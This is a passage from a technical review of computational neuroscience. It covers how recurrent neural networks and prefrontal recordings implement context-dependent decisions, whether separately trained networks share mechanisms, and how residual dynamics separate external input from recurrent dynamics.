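with time in units of the decay time. With pure direct input modulation ($d=1$), early and late tones should show the same difference. With no direct input modulation ($d=0$), the difference should be only 63% of its full size for a tone one time unit before the decision, and 95% for a tone three units before it. A rat with a steeply rising neural curve should therefore have a steeply falling behavioural one.

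The measurements agreed with this prediction. Across 14 points, one for each feature in each of the seven rats, the correlation between neural and behavioural slopes was $-0.73$ ($P<0.01$). Pagan and colleagues computed the neural slope from tones in the first half of each trial and the behavioural slope from tones in the second half, so the two measures did not depend on the same tones.

The sample is small, though. Two points from the same rat may not be independent, and the correlation for each feature alone was $-0.71$ with $P<0.1$, short of the usual 0.05 threshold. The number of neurons per rat ranged from 54 to 2,047, so some slopes were estimated from much more data than others. The prediction requires only that the rat reads out its position on the choice axis and that tones have the same effect whenever they arrive. A circuit that held evidence without a line attractor could meet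 both conditions. The correlation therefore supports a real difference between rats in how quickly context affects the choice axis, but is weaker evidence for the line attractor.

### What the decomposition assumes

During the tones, choice-related activity moved along a nearly straight line, which accounted for 73.3% of its variance. This is consistent with a **line attractor**, but a steadily growing external input could produce the same path. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) reports an early linear phase of accumulation followed by rotation in the monkey prefrontal cortex, and the rat recordings curved in a similar way. The analysis applies to the early phase, while the decision is forming.

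The choice axes for the two contexts were nearly parallel. They differed by 1.6 degrees on average, and the difference was not significant in six of the seven rats. But other researchers have found choice axes that rotate between contexts in the monkey parietal cortex. For such cases, Pagan and colleagues add a fourth component, which turns the triangle into a tetrahedron.

The neural analysis can distinguish indirect from direct effects only if the recurrent dynamics are slow enough relative to its 20-millisecond spike bins. If activity off the choice axis decays with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, only 18% of an indirect effect appears within one bin, so the effect looks gradual. If the time constant is 5 milliseconds, 98% appears and the effect looks direct. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that the smooth variation in speed between rats suggests slow enough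 dynamics in most of them. This is reassuring for rats with gradual responses but less so for rats with flat ones, because very fast recurrent dynamics would also produce flat responses.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the rat data cannot distinguish selection-vector modulation from indirect input modulation, because the selection vector is not directly observable. The monkey data are similarly ambiguous. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted them equally well with either changing recurrent dynamics or changing inputs.

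### Circuits that could do the selecting

A position in the triangle does not specify which connections produce it. Langdon and Engel, in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, address this question with a small circuit whose nodes have known roles. They model the activity $y$ of a large network as

$$y = Qz, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -z + f(w\,z + w_{\mathrm{in}}u),$$

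where $z$ holds the activity of a few nodes, $w$ their connections, $f$ the ReLU function and $u$ the task inputs. The columns of $Q$ are orthogonal patterns of activity in the large network, one for each node. The fit adjusts $Q$ and the connections to match both the recorded activity and the choices.

They first applied the method to a 50-unit RNN trained on the task with motion and colour. A circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice, explained 96% of the variance in activity on new trials. In this circuit, each context node inhibits the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature, which stops those nodes from driving the choice nodes. Modellers had proposed this kind of inhibition long before, but the 2013 recordings had seemed to rule it out.

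Langdon and Engel checked the circuit against the RNN's weights, which the fit had not used. If the circuit is correct, $Q^{\top}JQ$ should approximately equal $w$. Changing the circuit's connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\delta$ should correspond to adding $\delta\,q_i q_j^{\top}$ to the RNN's weights, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$. When they made such changes to the RNN, its choices changed as the circuit predicted.

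Langdon and Engel also fitted the circuit to the monkey recordings from 2013 and found a similar suppression of irrelevant features. Mante and colleagues found little suppression in the same data, but the two analyses measure activity along different axes. In the three-coordinate example above, the irrelevant response is 95% of the relevant one along the average input direction, and zero along the only input coordinate that affects the choice. Langdon and Engel argue that methods based on correlations with task variables tend to find directions like the average input direction. However, their account of the monkey data rests on the fit to existing recordings, and they did not test it with a matching perturbation of the cortex.

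Pagan and colleagues place an idealised version of this circuit at the triangle's corner for pure indirect input modulation. The two-unit network works in the same way. Its second unit acts as a sensory node that the context turns off before the signal reaches the unit that accumulates evidence.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, use networks with low-rank weight matrices to study what connections selection-vector modulation requires. In a rank-one network, $J$ is proportional to $mn^{\top}$ for two vectors $m$ and $n$. When the dynamics are written in terms of firing rates, the recurrent matrix is proportional to $Dm\,n^{\top}$, which has the left eigenvector $n$ whatever the gains are. The selection vector therefore always points along $n$, so context can act only by changing the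 input. Their trained rank-one networks solved the task this way and still had large averaged responses to the irrelevant feature.

They then built a rank-three network with pure selection-vector modulation. Each stimulus first activates an intermediate pattern, which in turn drives the accumulated decision. If $E$ denotes the strength of each link, the total effect of a stimulus in a network with both a direct and an intermediate route is

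$$E_{\text{input}\to\text{decision}} + E_{\text{input}\to\text{intermediate}}\;E_{\text{intermediate}\to\text{decision}}.$$

In the rank-three network, the stimulus affects the decision through an intermediate pattern. Context switches the link from this pattern to the decision on or off, but leaves the link from the stimulus to the pattern unchanged. Selection-vector modulation needs this extra stage because context acts only through the gains of the units. The two-dimensional version in the table doesn't need it because its linear dynamics are set by hand. Zhang, Feng and Min derive signatures of selection-vector modulation in single neurons and populations from their analysis. These signatures also involve activity outside the choice axis, so they could help where measurements along that axis cannot.

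Selection may also begin before the prefrontal cortex. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings from rats that had to respond to either the pitch or the location of a 250-millisecond sound, depending on the context. The primary auditory cortex represented both features along a sensory axis that was similar in the two contexts, and it also represented the relevant feature along an additional axis. The medial prefrontal cortex represented only the decision.

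Barbosa and colleagues trained a rank-one RNN on a similar task and found that it relied on at least three groups of units. Each context lowered the gain of one group, so that only the group for the relevant feature passed its signal to the output. Units with lower gain had higher firing rates before the sound. The model therefore predicted two groups of neurons, each firing less before the sound in the context where it transmits its preferred stimulus. The team found a similar organisation in the auditory cortex.

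These results support early selection more strongly than the monkey recordings do, but the tasks differ. A rat that classifies one short sound has little need to accumulate evidence, while the monkeys and the rats in the tone experiment had to combine evidence over most of a second or longer. Whether brains filter early or late may depend on the task, and Pagan and colleagues suggest that it could also vary between individuals.

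## Checking whether other networks use the same mechanism

A mechanism found in one trained network might be specific to that network. To check, researchers train many networks on the same task and compare their mechanisms. If all the networks use the same mechanism, there may be few other ways to solve the task, and a brain that performs it may use that mechanism too. If the networks differ, each mechanism is one of several hypotheses about how the brain performs the task.

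### Shared fixed points, different geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case that different networks use the same mechanism, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, the sine-wave generator, and a version of the context task in which the output is the running sum of the relevant input. They varied the architecture (a standard RNN or one of three gated designs), the activation function (tanh or ReLU), the number of units, and the penalty on large weights. This gave 96 configurations, each trained from 30 random starts.

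They used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to compare the geometry of the networks' activity. This method keeps the directions in which each network's activity varies most, finds the linear combinations of them that are most correlated across two networks, and averages those correlations. The scores grouped networks by architecture and by type of unit. In the context task, an untrained network could score as more similar to a trained one than a trained tanh network did to a trained ReLU network. A high score therefore does not show that two networks do the task in the same way.

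The fixed points varied much less. For the flip-flop task, the researchers turned each network into a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network near each point 100 times and used the links to record how often it ended up at each of the others. The graphs were very similar across architectures. A representative network had eight stable points, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. Three independent one-bit memories, each with two attractors and a saddle between them, would have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points of the same kinds: eight stable, twelve with one unstable direction, six with two and one with three. The 2013 flip-flop network fits this pattern only partly, because two of its fixed points had four unstable directions.

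In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, with a slightly unstable oscillation close to that frequency. In the context task, they had approximate line attractors. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that this "computational scaffold" often appears universal, but the geometry does not.

One step in the researchers' analysis biases it towards finding agreement between networks. Graphs can be compared only if they have the same number of nodes, so the researchers discarded flip-flop networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they are the ones most likely to work differently. The context networks did not fully agree either. Standard RNNs accumulated the input along a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the sum over several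 modes.

### Tasks with several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Their simplest case is a network of two units that starts at $(1,0)$ and must be at $(0,1)$ after 10 time units. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random starting weights. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle that passed close to it, and others passed through the target and then decayed to zero. All three kinds solve the task because it only specifies where the network must be at that one time.

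They then trained 400 standard RNNs on each of three tasks from neuroscience, using the same training settings throughout:

- **Interval reproduction.** The network receives two pulses, called Ready and Set, 20 to 50 time steps apart. It must produce a third pulse, Go, after the same interval has passed again.
- **Delayed discrimination.** The network receives two pulses of different heights, separated by a delay, and must indicate which was larger.
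- **Interval discrimination.** Two pulses mark out two successive intervals, and the network must indicate which interval was longer.

In the delayed discrimination task, some networks stored the height of the first pulse at an approximate fixed point, and others stored it in a limit cycle. Both kinds performed well within the range of delays used in training. With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of a limit-cycle network began to oscillate.

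Networks trained on interval reproduction also solved the task in several ways. In one network, Ready started the state along a path that led to the Go response, and Set moved the state back to an earlier point on that path. If Set came too late, this network produced Go before Set arrived. Another network timed the two intervals in separate regions of state space. The two networks behaved differently only on trials outside the trained range.

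To classify the networks, Turner and colleagues simulated each one for a long time with various inputs. They merged states that gave the same output and had the same past and future under those inputs, which reduced each network to a small graph. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the interval-reproduction networks. The common graphs depended on the architecture, and the most frequent one among networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) never occurred among the 400 standard RNNs. A classifier that used only activity from ordinary trials predicted a network's graph better than chance, but it confused the two most common graphs, which differ only in what happens after the Go pulse.

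The two studies are compatible. Turner and colleagues tested networks trained on the context task and found that they differed in degree but not in kind, which agrees with the 2019 result. They suggest that the 2019 tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own tasks require one only at the end of the trial.

How often a task requires an output cannot fully explain whether networks use the same mechanism. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, a brief pulse selects one of four frequency bands, and the network's output has to stay in that band for four seconds. The 20 networks switched rhythm by activating different units, shifting the average level of activity, or changing the relative timing of the units so that some oscillations cancelled out. The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs. The score measured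 only the share of the output's power in the correct band, so the wave's size and exact shape could vary. How tightly the task specifies the output may therefore matter as much as how often it requires one.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Comparing fixed points by hand is slow, and it works badly for networks that rely on transients. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed a single number for the difference between two networks' dynamics. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) has four steps:

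1. Record the activity of both networks over time.
2. Join several successive states into one longer vector.
3. For each network, fit a matrix that predicts the next long vector from the present one.
4. Rotate or reflect one matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measure the difference that remains.

If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the fitted matrices, the distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{DSA}}(A_1,A_2) = \min_{Q}\,\lVert A_1 - Q A_2 Q^{-1}\rVert_F.$$

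The minimum is over orthogonal matrices $Q$, which are rotations and reflections. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Step 2 uses a longer history because that makes the next state easier to predict with a linear rule. For example, two successive positions of a pendulum show which way it is moving.

SVCCA does not depend on the order of time points, so shuffling both recordings in the same way would leave its score unchanged but would change the matrices in DSA. Ostrow and colleagues illustrate the difference between dynamics and geometry with three systems: a switch between two stable states, a line attractor, and a point attractor.

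DSA still compares only recorded activity, so it cannot tell a limit cycle from a neutral orbit if the states of both networks travel around a circle at the same steady speed. The matrix it fits also includes the effects of external inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes an extension that separates these effects from the network's own dynamics.

Restricting $Q$ to rotations and reflections has consequences too. Consider two networks in which one unit drives another, with one-step matrices

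$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 10 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Measuring the second unit on a scale ten times coarser turns $A_2$ into $A_1$, so the two have the same dynamics up to a change of coordinates. But the DSA distance between them is 9, because rotation cannot change the size of a matrix. This sensitivity to scale is a fault if the units of measurement are arbitrary, but it is useful if the size of the activity matters, as in non-normal amplification.

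Godara and colleagues argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems are conjugate. Besides missing genuine matches like the one above, DSA can find false ones, because a rotation sometimes aligns the linear descriptions of two systems even though no relabelling of states connects them. Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, searches over candidate relabellings. Each candidate determines a matrix $P$, which describes how the measurements change under it, and the score is the smallest value of

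$$\frac{\lVert P A_1 - A_2 P\rVert_F}{\lVert P\rVert_F}.$$

They tested both methods on the logistic map, $x \to kx(1-x)$, which settles at a fixed point for $k=2$ and is chaotic for $k=4$. After they distorted the states with a known smooth map, their method still identified the matching systems, but DSA did not. However, they had supplied a family of relabellings that contained the correct one, and nobody knows such a family in advance for two networks of 100 units.

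A DSA distance also has no fixed scale, because it depends on the length of the history and the size of the fitted matrices. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the same settings for all networks trained on a given task. They also measured a noise floor by splitting each network's trials in half and computing the distance between the halves. Its 95% interval was 0.011 to 0.013 for the simplest flip-flop task and 0.057 to 0.102 for the simplest sine-wave task. A distance of 0.05 would therefore indicate a real difference between two flip-flop networks, but could be noise between two sine-wave networks. Distances between separately trained networks averaged about ten times the noise floor.

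### Harder tasks and the contravariance principle

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble one another more. They called this the contravariance principle. If it holds, it would support using trained networks to model the brain, because brains face hard tasks.

Huang and colleagues tested the principle on 3,400 RNNs. They used the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine-wave generation and path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and direction. For each condition they trained 50 networks from different random weights, usually with 128 units, and stopped training at the same level of error. They measured variation in three ways:

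- **Dynamics:** the average DSA distance between pairs of networks.
- **Weights:** the distance between recurrent weight matrices after the best renumbering of the units, $\min_P \lVert W_1 - P^{\top}W_2P\rVert_F$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix.
- **Behaviour:** the spread of the networks' errors on trials twice as long as those in training. For delayed discrimination, they doubled only the delay.

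They then changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for high rank or many connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The main way to make a task harder was to add channels, so that a network had to do several copies of the task at once. Lengthening the delay also made delayed discrimination harder, as did requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. Requiring the size also produced additional line attractors.

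**Feature learning** is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity. A network can solve some tasks by adjusting its weights only slightly and relying on the random responses it started with. Networks trained this way keep much of their starting dynamics, which differ from one network to the next. Stronger feature learning moves the weights further and makes the dynamics more alike across networks. It also raised the average error on longer trials, so the greater spread in behaviour across networks may result from overfitting.

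Larger networks normally rely more on their random starting responses, so the researchers rescaled the weights and learning rates to hold feature learning roughly constant when comparing networks of different sizes. Without this control, making networks larger can make their dynamics less alike.

These results support the principle, with some reservations. In all four tasks, the noise floor was also lower for the hardest version than for the easiest. For the flip-flop, it fell from 0.011–0.013 to 0.006–0.009. Part of the apparent convergence could therefore come from a change in the scale of the measure, and dividing each distance by its noise floor would show how much. In addition, reversing the sign of a unit in a tanh network, along with its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the computation unchanged, but the two networks count as different under the measure of weights.

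How a task is made harder also matters. Adding channels adds constraints but no new strategies, whereas Turner and colleagues point out that a complex task might allow more algorithms. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution to future work.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for layered networks without recurrence. They define a task's difficulty for a given layer as the smallest number $m$ of units whose nonlinearity the layer must use to solve the task. If linear maps (plus constants) match the activity of two networks at two successive layers, then at least $m$ units in the earlier layer have an individual counterpart in the other network.

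The reason is easiest to see with ReLU units, each of which puts a bend in the next layer's response at the inputs where it turns on. A linear map can neither create nor remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks have to line up unit by unit. A second theorem shows that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, a match at the last layer implies a match at every earlier layer.

The theory does not explain the results for RNNs. It concerns networks with little or no spare capacity, whereas an RNN with 128 units has far more capacity than it needs to store three bits. Larger networks agreed more closely with one another, even though they have more spare capacity. The theorem also predicts that networks trained on hard tasks will have matching units, but the RNNs' weights became less alike as their tasks became harder.

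### Training settings that select a mechanism

Agreement between networks can also depend on choices unrelated to the task. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 RNNs on tasks with a delay. In a simplified version, the output must stay at zero for a set time and then switch to one for a short response period. Some networks moved slowly along a line of slow points and then settled. Others developed a limit cycle and used part of the loop to time the delay. Both kinds activated their units in sequence during the trial, and they could be told apart only afterwards, when the limit cycle repeated the sequence.

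The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, helped determine the mechanism. For the same delay, higher rates tended to produce limit cycles and the lowest rates produced slow points. One network first formed a line of slow points and later replaced it with a limit cycle, so the mechanism can also depend on when training stops. Adding a 30-millisecond waiting period after the response made limit cycles much more common.

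A one-dimensional model helps explain why slow points are hard to learn for long delays:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 + r.$$

For small positive $r$, the state takes time $T \approx \pi/\sqrt{r}$ to pass through the slow region. Doubling the delay requires reducing $r$ to a quarter of its value, which makes the delay eight times as sensitive to a change in $r$, so the same training step is more likely to overshoot. In the analysis by Kurtkaya and colleagues, the highest learning rate that works falls as the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay lowers that rate by a factor of 16 to 32.

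### Searching for solutions that training misses

Varying the random seed or the learning rate may still leave whole classes of solution undiscovered. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, search for them directly. They train a reference network, then train a new one on the same task with a penalty for resembling it. The new network minimises

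$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mu\,S, \qquad S = 1 - \min_M \frac{\lVert R_2 M - R_1\rVert^2}{\lVert R_1\rVert^2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ contain the firing rates of the reference and new networks, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $S$ is the share of the reference activity that a linear map can predict from the new network. The researchers can repeat the procedure, penalising a third network for resembling either of the other two.

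The penalty needs two precautions to work. Before computing $S$, they remove the part of the activity that affects the output, since any two networks that solve the task must share it. They also predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. If they predicted in the other direction, the new network could contain a copy of the reference solution masked by large amounts of irrelevant activity.

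They applied the method to three tasks and compared the results with 40 ordinary networks for each:

- **Context-dependent integration.** All the ordinary networks had a line of approximate fixed points for each context. In the penalised network, the activity oscillated, and its fixed points were unstable and did not store the sum.
- **The 3-bit flip-flop.** The first penalised network had no stable fixed points at the eight output states. The second had fixed points there, but they did not attract nearby states.
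- **MemoryPro.** The ordinary networks stored the angle on a ring attractor. In the first penalised network, the activity rotated during the delay, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it.

These networks do not use fixed points as memory, but they may still have attractors. For example, a network could store each combination of bits as a separate limit cycle, an attractor that a search for fixed points would not reveal.

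Ordinary networks usually performed better than penalised ones under training conditions, but some penalised networks did better under harder conditions. The second penalised network was moderately more accurate on the context task and the flip-flop when noise was high, and the first was clearly more accurate on MemoryPro when both noise and the share of time spent remembering were high. Qian and Pehlevan studied only two penalised networks per task in detail, so their results prove that such solutions exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

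They also acknowledge that the alternatives may be unrealistic. In the context task, recordings from animals contain stable linear signals for both features, which the ordinary networks also have but the penalised networks lack.

### Small weights, low activity and resistance to noise

A follow-up asks why ordinary training favours persistent activity. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analyse a task simple enough to treat mathematically. A linear network receives a pulse of size $z$ and must output $z$ after a delay $T$:

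$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Wx + b\,u(t), \qquad y = c^{\top}x, \qquad y(T) = z.$$

Time is in units of the leak, and the readout vector $c$ has length 1. The output can take any value before and after $T$, so many networks solve the task. The researchers rank these solutions by how small two quantities are, the squared size of the weights and the total activity $E_x = \int_0^\infty |x|^2\,dt$ for a pulse of size 1.

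If only the weights matter and the delay is at least one time unit, the best recurrent matrix is $W = \alpha\,cc^{\top}$, with $\alpha$ just below 1. The network then has a single persistent mode, which works like a slightly leaky line attractor. Gradient descent from small starting weights leads to a similar solution even without an explicit penalty.

If only activity matters, persistence is wasteful because the network stays active throughout the delay, although its output is read only once. Any network with $N$ units has an activity cost of at least $T/N$. A feedforward chain that amplifies the signal at every link comes close to this bound, at about $\pi T/N$ when the input weights are chosen well. Its activity stays tiny for most of the delay, grows just in time for the readout and then decays.

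Low activity makes the network sensitive to noise. Let $p(t)$ be the vector that gives the change in the final output caused by a small push to the state at time $t$. For a pulse of size 1, the final output is 1 regardless of the moment from which one computes it, so

$$p(t)\cdot x(t) = 1 \quad \text{throughout the delay.}$$

When $x$ is small, $p$ must be large. Integrating over the delay gives

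$$E_x\,E_p \ge T^2,$$

where $E_p$ is the total squared sensitivity. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the units produces output noise in proportion to the squared sensitivity over the delay.

The size of the trade-off is clear from an example with $T=10$. For a single mode, the activity cost is lowest when $\alpha = 0.95$:

| | One persistent mode | Amplifying chain of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cost $E_x$ | 27 | About 0.31 |
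| Squared size of $W$ | 0.90 | More than 18,000 |
| Variance of output noise | $6.3\,\sigma^2$ | At least $318\,\sigma^2$ |

Between these extremes, the best chain length in a simplified model is proportional to $\kappa^{-1/4}\,T^{3/4}$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Lowering $\kappa$ by a factor of 16 doubles the best length.

Such a chain is easy to overlook in a plot of the activity. Because the signal grows along the chain, most of the variance lies close to the readout direction, while the output is most sensitive to pushes along directions with little variance. In the optimised networks, the activity appeared to occupy only a few dimensions even when the weight matrix had high rank. Penalising noise sensitivity made the activity larger during the delay and spread it over more dimensions.

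Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. When Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks to remember one of two stimuli, a high penalty on weights produced a stable fixed point for each stimulus. When the weight penalty was below a critical level relative to the penalty on activity, the fixed points disappeared and the networks relied on transient activity.

They also compared networks with recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, a region involved in planning movements. The mice had to remember whether to respond left or right. They trained networks to reproduce one signal from the recordings, the activity along the direction that distinguishes the two choices, up to just after the cue to respond. They then checked how well each network predicted the rest of the signal. With a high penalty on weights, the predicted signal levelled off when it should have decayed, and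 with a high penalty on activity it decayed too soon.

Networks trained with noise and an intermediate penalty on activity matched best. Small pushes along low-variance directions could also reverse their choices, an effect that earlier work had inferred for this brain region. The match suggests that the circuit is plausibly under pressure to keep activity low, but other penalties might produce a similar result. For example, a neuron may be penalized for departing from its usual firing rate rather than for firing.

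### What agreement implies about a brain

Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that properties shared by many architectures are determined mainly by the task, so we should expect them in a brain that performs the same task. But their networks were also all trained by gradient descent, and all 96 configurations included some penalty on large weights. In the linear recall task, a preference for small weights is enough to select a persistent mode even though other solutions exist. In the context task, most of the networks that Pagan and colleagues trained shared one mechanism, although others also work. Agreement across architectures therefore supports a claim about the task only if it persists when the training method and its penalties change.

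A mechanism that different networks share is still a sensible first hypothesis about a brain. But finding it in a brain gives little evidence about which model is right in its details, because networks with quite different designs predict it too. A brain that uses a different mechanism can be more informative, because the difference suggests that the brain faces a constraint the networks did not have, such as the need to limit the energy its activity uses.

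When trained networks use different mechanisms, researchers have a list of mechanisms to look for and often a way to tell them apart. The tests that separated Turner's networks, such as longer delays and late pulses, could also be used with animals. Tests that depend on what happens after a trial are less reliable. Kurtkaya and colleagues note that functional connections in the brain can reorganise between the start and end of a trial, so a circuit that used a limit cycle to time its response might never repeat the cycle.

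## Separating external input from recurrent dynamics

A researcher who trains a network chooses its inputs. In a brain experiment, the researcher knows the stimulus, but other brain areas process it before it reaches the recorded neurons, and they may add other signals. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, a collection of simulated datasets for testing models of neural activity, describes external inputs as typically unobservable, so modellers have to infer them from the activity they cause. Many combinations of input and recurrent dynamics cause the same activity on average, so even recordings of every neuron in an area can leave the mechanism undetermined.

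### One average trajectory, three systems

Suppose the average activity of a system with one variable rises steadily from zero, so that $x=t$. All three of these systems produce it:

| System | Recurrent dynamics | Input | A displacement of 0.1 after one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $dx/dt = -x + (1+t)$ | Pull activity back to zero | Rises | 0.04 |
| $dx/dt = 1$ | None | Constant | 0.10 |
| $dx/dt = x + (1-t)$ | Amplify activity | Falls | 0.27 |

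In the top row, the input has to keep growing because the leak grows with $x$. In the bottom row, activity increasingly drives itself, so the input can fade. The same construction works for any flow field. If the average trajectory is $\bar{x}(t)$ and the recurrent dynamics are $f(x)$, then the input

$$u(t) = \frac{d\bar{x}}{dt} - f(\bar{x}(t))$$

reproduces the average exactly. Even a perfect measurement of one average therefore places no constraint on $f$, as long as the input can take any form and reach every direction in state space.

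Displacements behave differently because the input affects the displaced and undisplaced states equally and so cancels in their difference. In the three systems, a displacement $\delta$ follows $d\delta/dt=-\delta$, $d\delta/dt=0$ and $d\delta/dt=\delta$ respectively, which gives the values in the last column.

Averages from a second task condition can also distinguish the three systems, but only if the input is known to be the same in both conditions. In that case, if one condition starts at 0 and the other at 0.1, the gap between their averages after one time unit identifies the system. If the input may differ between conditions, any of the three systems could produce a gap of any size.

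### Estimating the dynamics from residuals

An experimenter does not have to create the displacements, because neural activity varies between repetitions of the same condition. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, use this variability. A residual is the difference between the activity on one trial and the average for that condition. If residuals are small and the input varies between trials only through brief random fluctuations, then

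$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx A(t)\,\delta + \text{noise},$$

where $A(t)$ is the Jacobian of the recurrent dynamics at $\bar{x}(t)$. It can change during a trial because the average trajectory passes through different parts of the flow field. The analysis has five steps:

1. Average the activity over all trials of a condition, separately for each time bin.
2. Subtract this average from each trial.
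3. Find the few directions in state space along which earlier residuals predict later ones.
4. For each time bin, estimate the matrix that best predicts the next residual from the present one.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of each matrix, which show whether residuals shrink, grow or rotate.

Step 4 needs a correction for measurement noise, because spike counts measure the underlying activity only roughly. Take a single variable whose true residual $r_t$ follows $r_{t+1}=a\,r_t+w_t$, and let the measured value be $y_t=r_t+e_t$, with $w_t$ and $e_t$ independent from one time bin to the next. Ordinary regression of $y_{t+1}$ on $y_t$ gives

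$$a\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_t)+\mathrm{Var}(e_t)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a true value of 0.9 appears as 0.45. With 50-millisecond bins, the time constant then appears to be about 63 milliseconds instead of 475. The error can also hide instability, since a true value of 1.1 would appear as 0.55.

Galgali and colleagues avoid this with two-stage least squares, a technique familiar from econometrics. The first stage predicts the present residual from earlier ones. The measurement noise in the present bin is unrelated to earlier bins, so the prediction leaves it out. The second stage regresses the next residual on this prediction. With a single earlier bin, the estimate is

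$$\hat{a} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_{t+1},\,y_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(y_t,\,y_{t-1})} = a.$$

Each covariance involves two different time bins, so measurement noise adds to neither. The method is less precise when residuals fade quickly, because both covariances are then close to zero.

Even a perfect estimate of $A(t)$ does not recover the input completely. If the flow field itself stays the same during the trial and the input simply adds to it, then

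$$f(\bar{x}(t)) = f(\bar{x}(0)) + \int_0^t A(s)\,\frac{d\bar{x}}{ds}\,ds.$$

The starting value $f(\bar{x}(0))$ remains unknown, so the analysis recovers changes in the input but not its baseline. For the system $dx/dt=1$, neither averages nor residuals can show whether the constant drift comes from external input or from the circuit.

### Stable dynamics in the monkey prefrontal cortex

Galgali and colleagues applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques that reported perceptual decisions with eye movements. The residual dynamics changed during a trial but were consistently stable. This counts against accounts in which the recorded population reaches a decision by amplifying small differences, since residuals near a saddle should grow along its unstable direction.

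Sorting trials by the animal's choice can make a saddle look more stable than it is. A trial that drifts towards the other choice ends up in the other group, so the spread within each group understates how strongly the flow field pushes trials apart. An analysis that defines conditions partly by the animal's choice therefore needs a simulated saddle as a control.

Galgali and colleagues also concluded from the residuals that input from upstream areas drives the strong rotation of average activity during the eye movements. Recurrent dynamics and a rotating input can both move the average around a circle, but they affect residuals differently. Under the recurrent dynamics $dx/dt=\omega Rx$, where $\omega$ is the angular speed and $R$ a quarter turn, a residual would rotate with the average and keep its size. In a leaky population driven by a rotating input, $dx/dt=-x+u(t)$, a residual would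 shrink without rotating. A rotating average is therefore weak evidence for rotational dynamics within the recorded area.

### Noise that is correlated over time

The two-stage method removes measurement noise only if it is independent between bins. It also assumes that the fluctuations that drive the population, $w_t$ above, do not persist. Fluctuations from another brain area may well persist, because that area has recurrent dynamics too. Suppose each fluctuation carries over to the next bin by a factor $\rho$:

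$$r_{t+1} = a\,r_t + w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = \rho\,w_t + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is independent noise. For a stable population whose variability has settled to a constant level, the two-stage estimate with one earlier bin becomes

$$\hat{a} = a + \frac{\rho^2(1-a^2)}{a+\rho}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $\rho=0.8$, the estimate is 0.87, so in 50-millisecond bins, a population with a time constant of 72 milliseconds appears to have one of 357 milliseconds. If $a=0$, the estimate equals $\rho$, so a population with no memory appears to have its input's memory. Predicting from older residuals does not remove the error, because the estimate then approaches the larger of $a$ and $\rho$.

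Swapping $a$ and $\rho$ leaves the statistics of $r_t$ exactly the same, so a fast population with slowly varying input and a slow population with quickly varying input produce statistically identical residuals. More data would therefore not resolve the ambiguity either. An experimenter could resolve it by recording the upstream area at the same time and measuring how long its fluctuations last.

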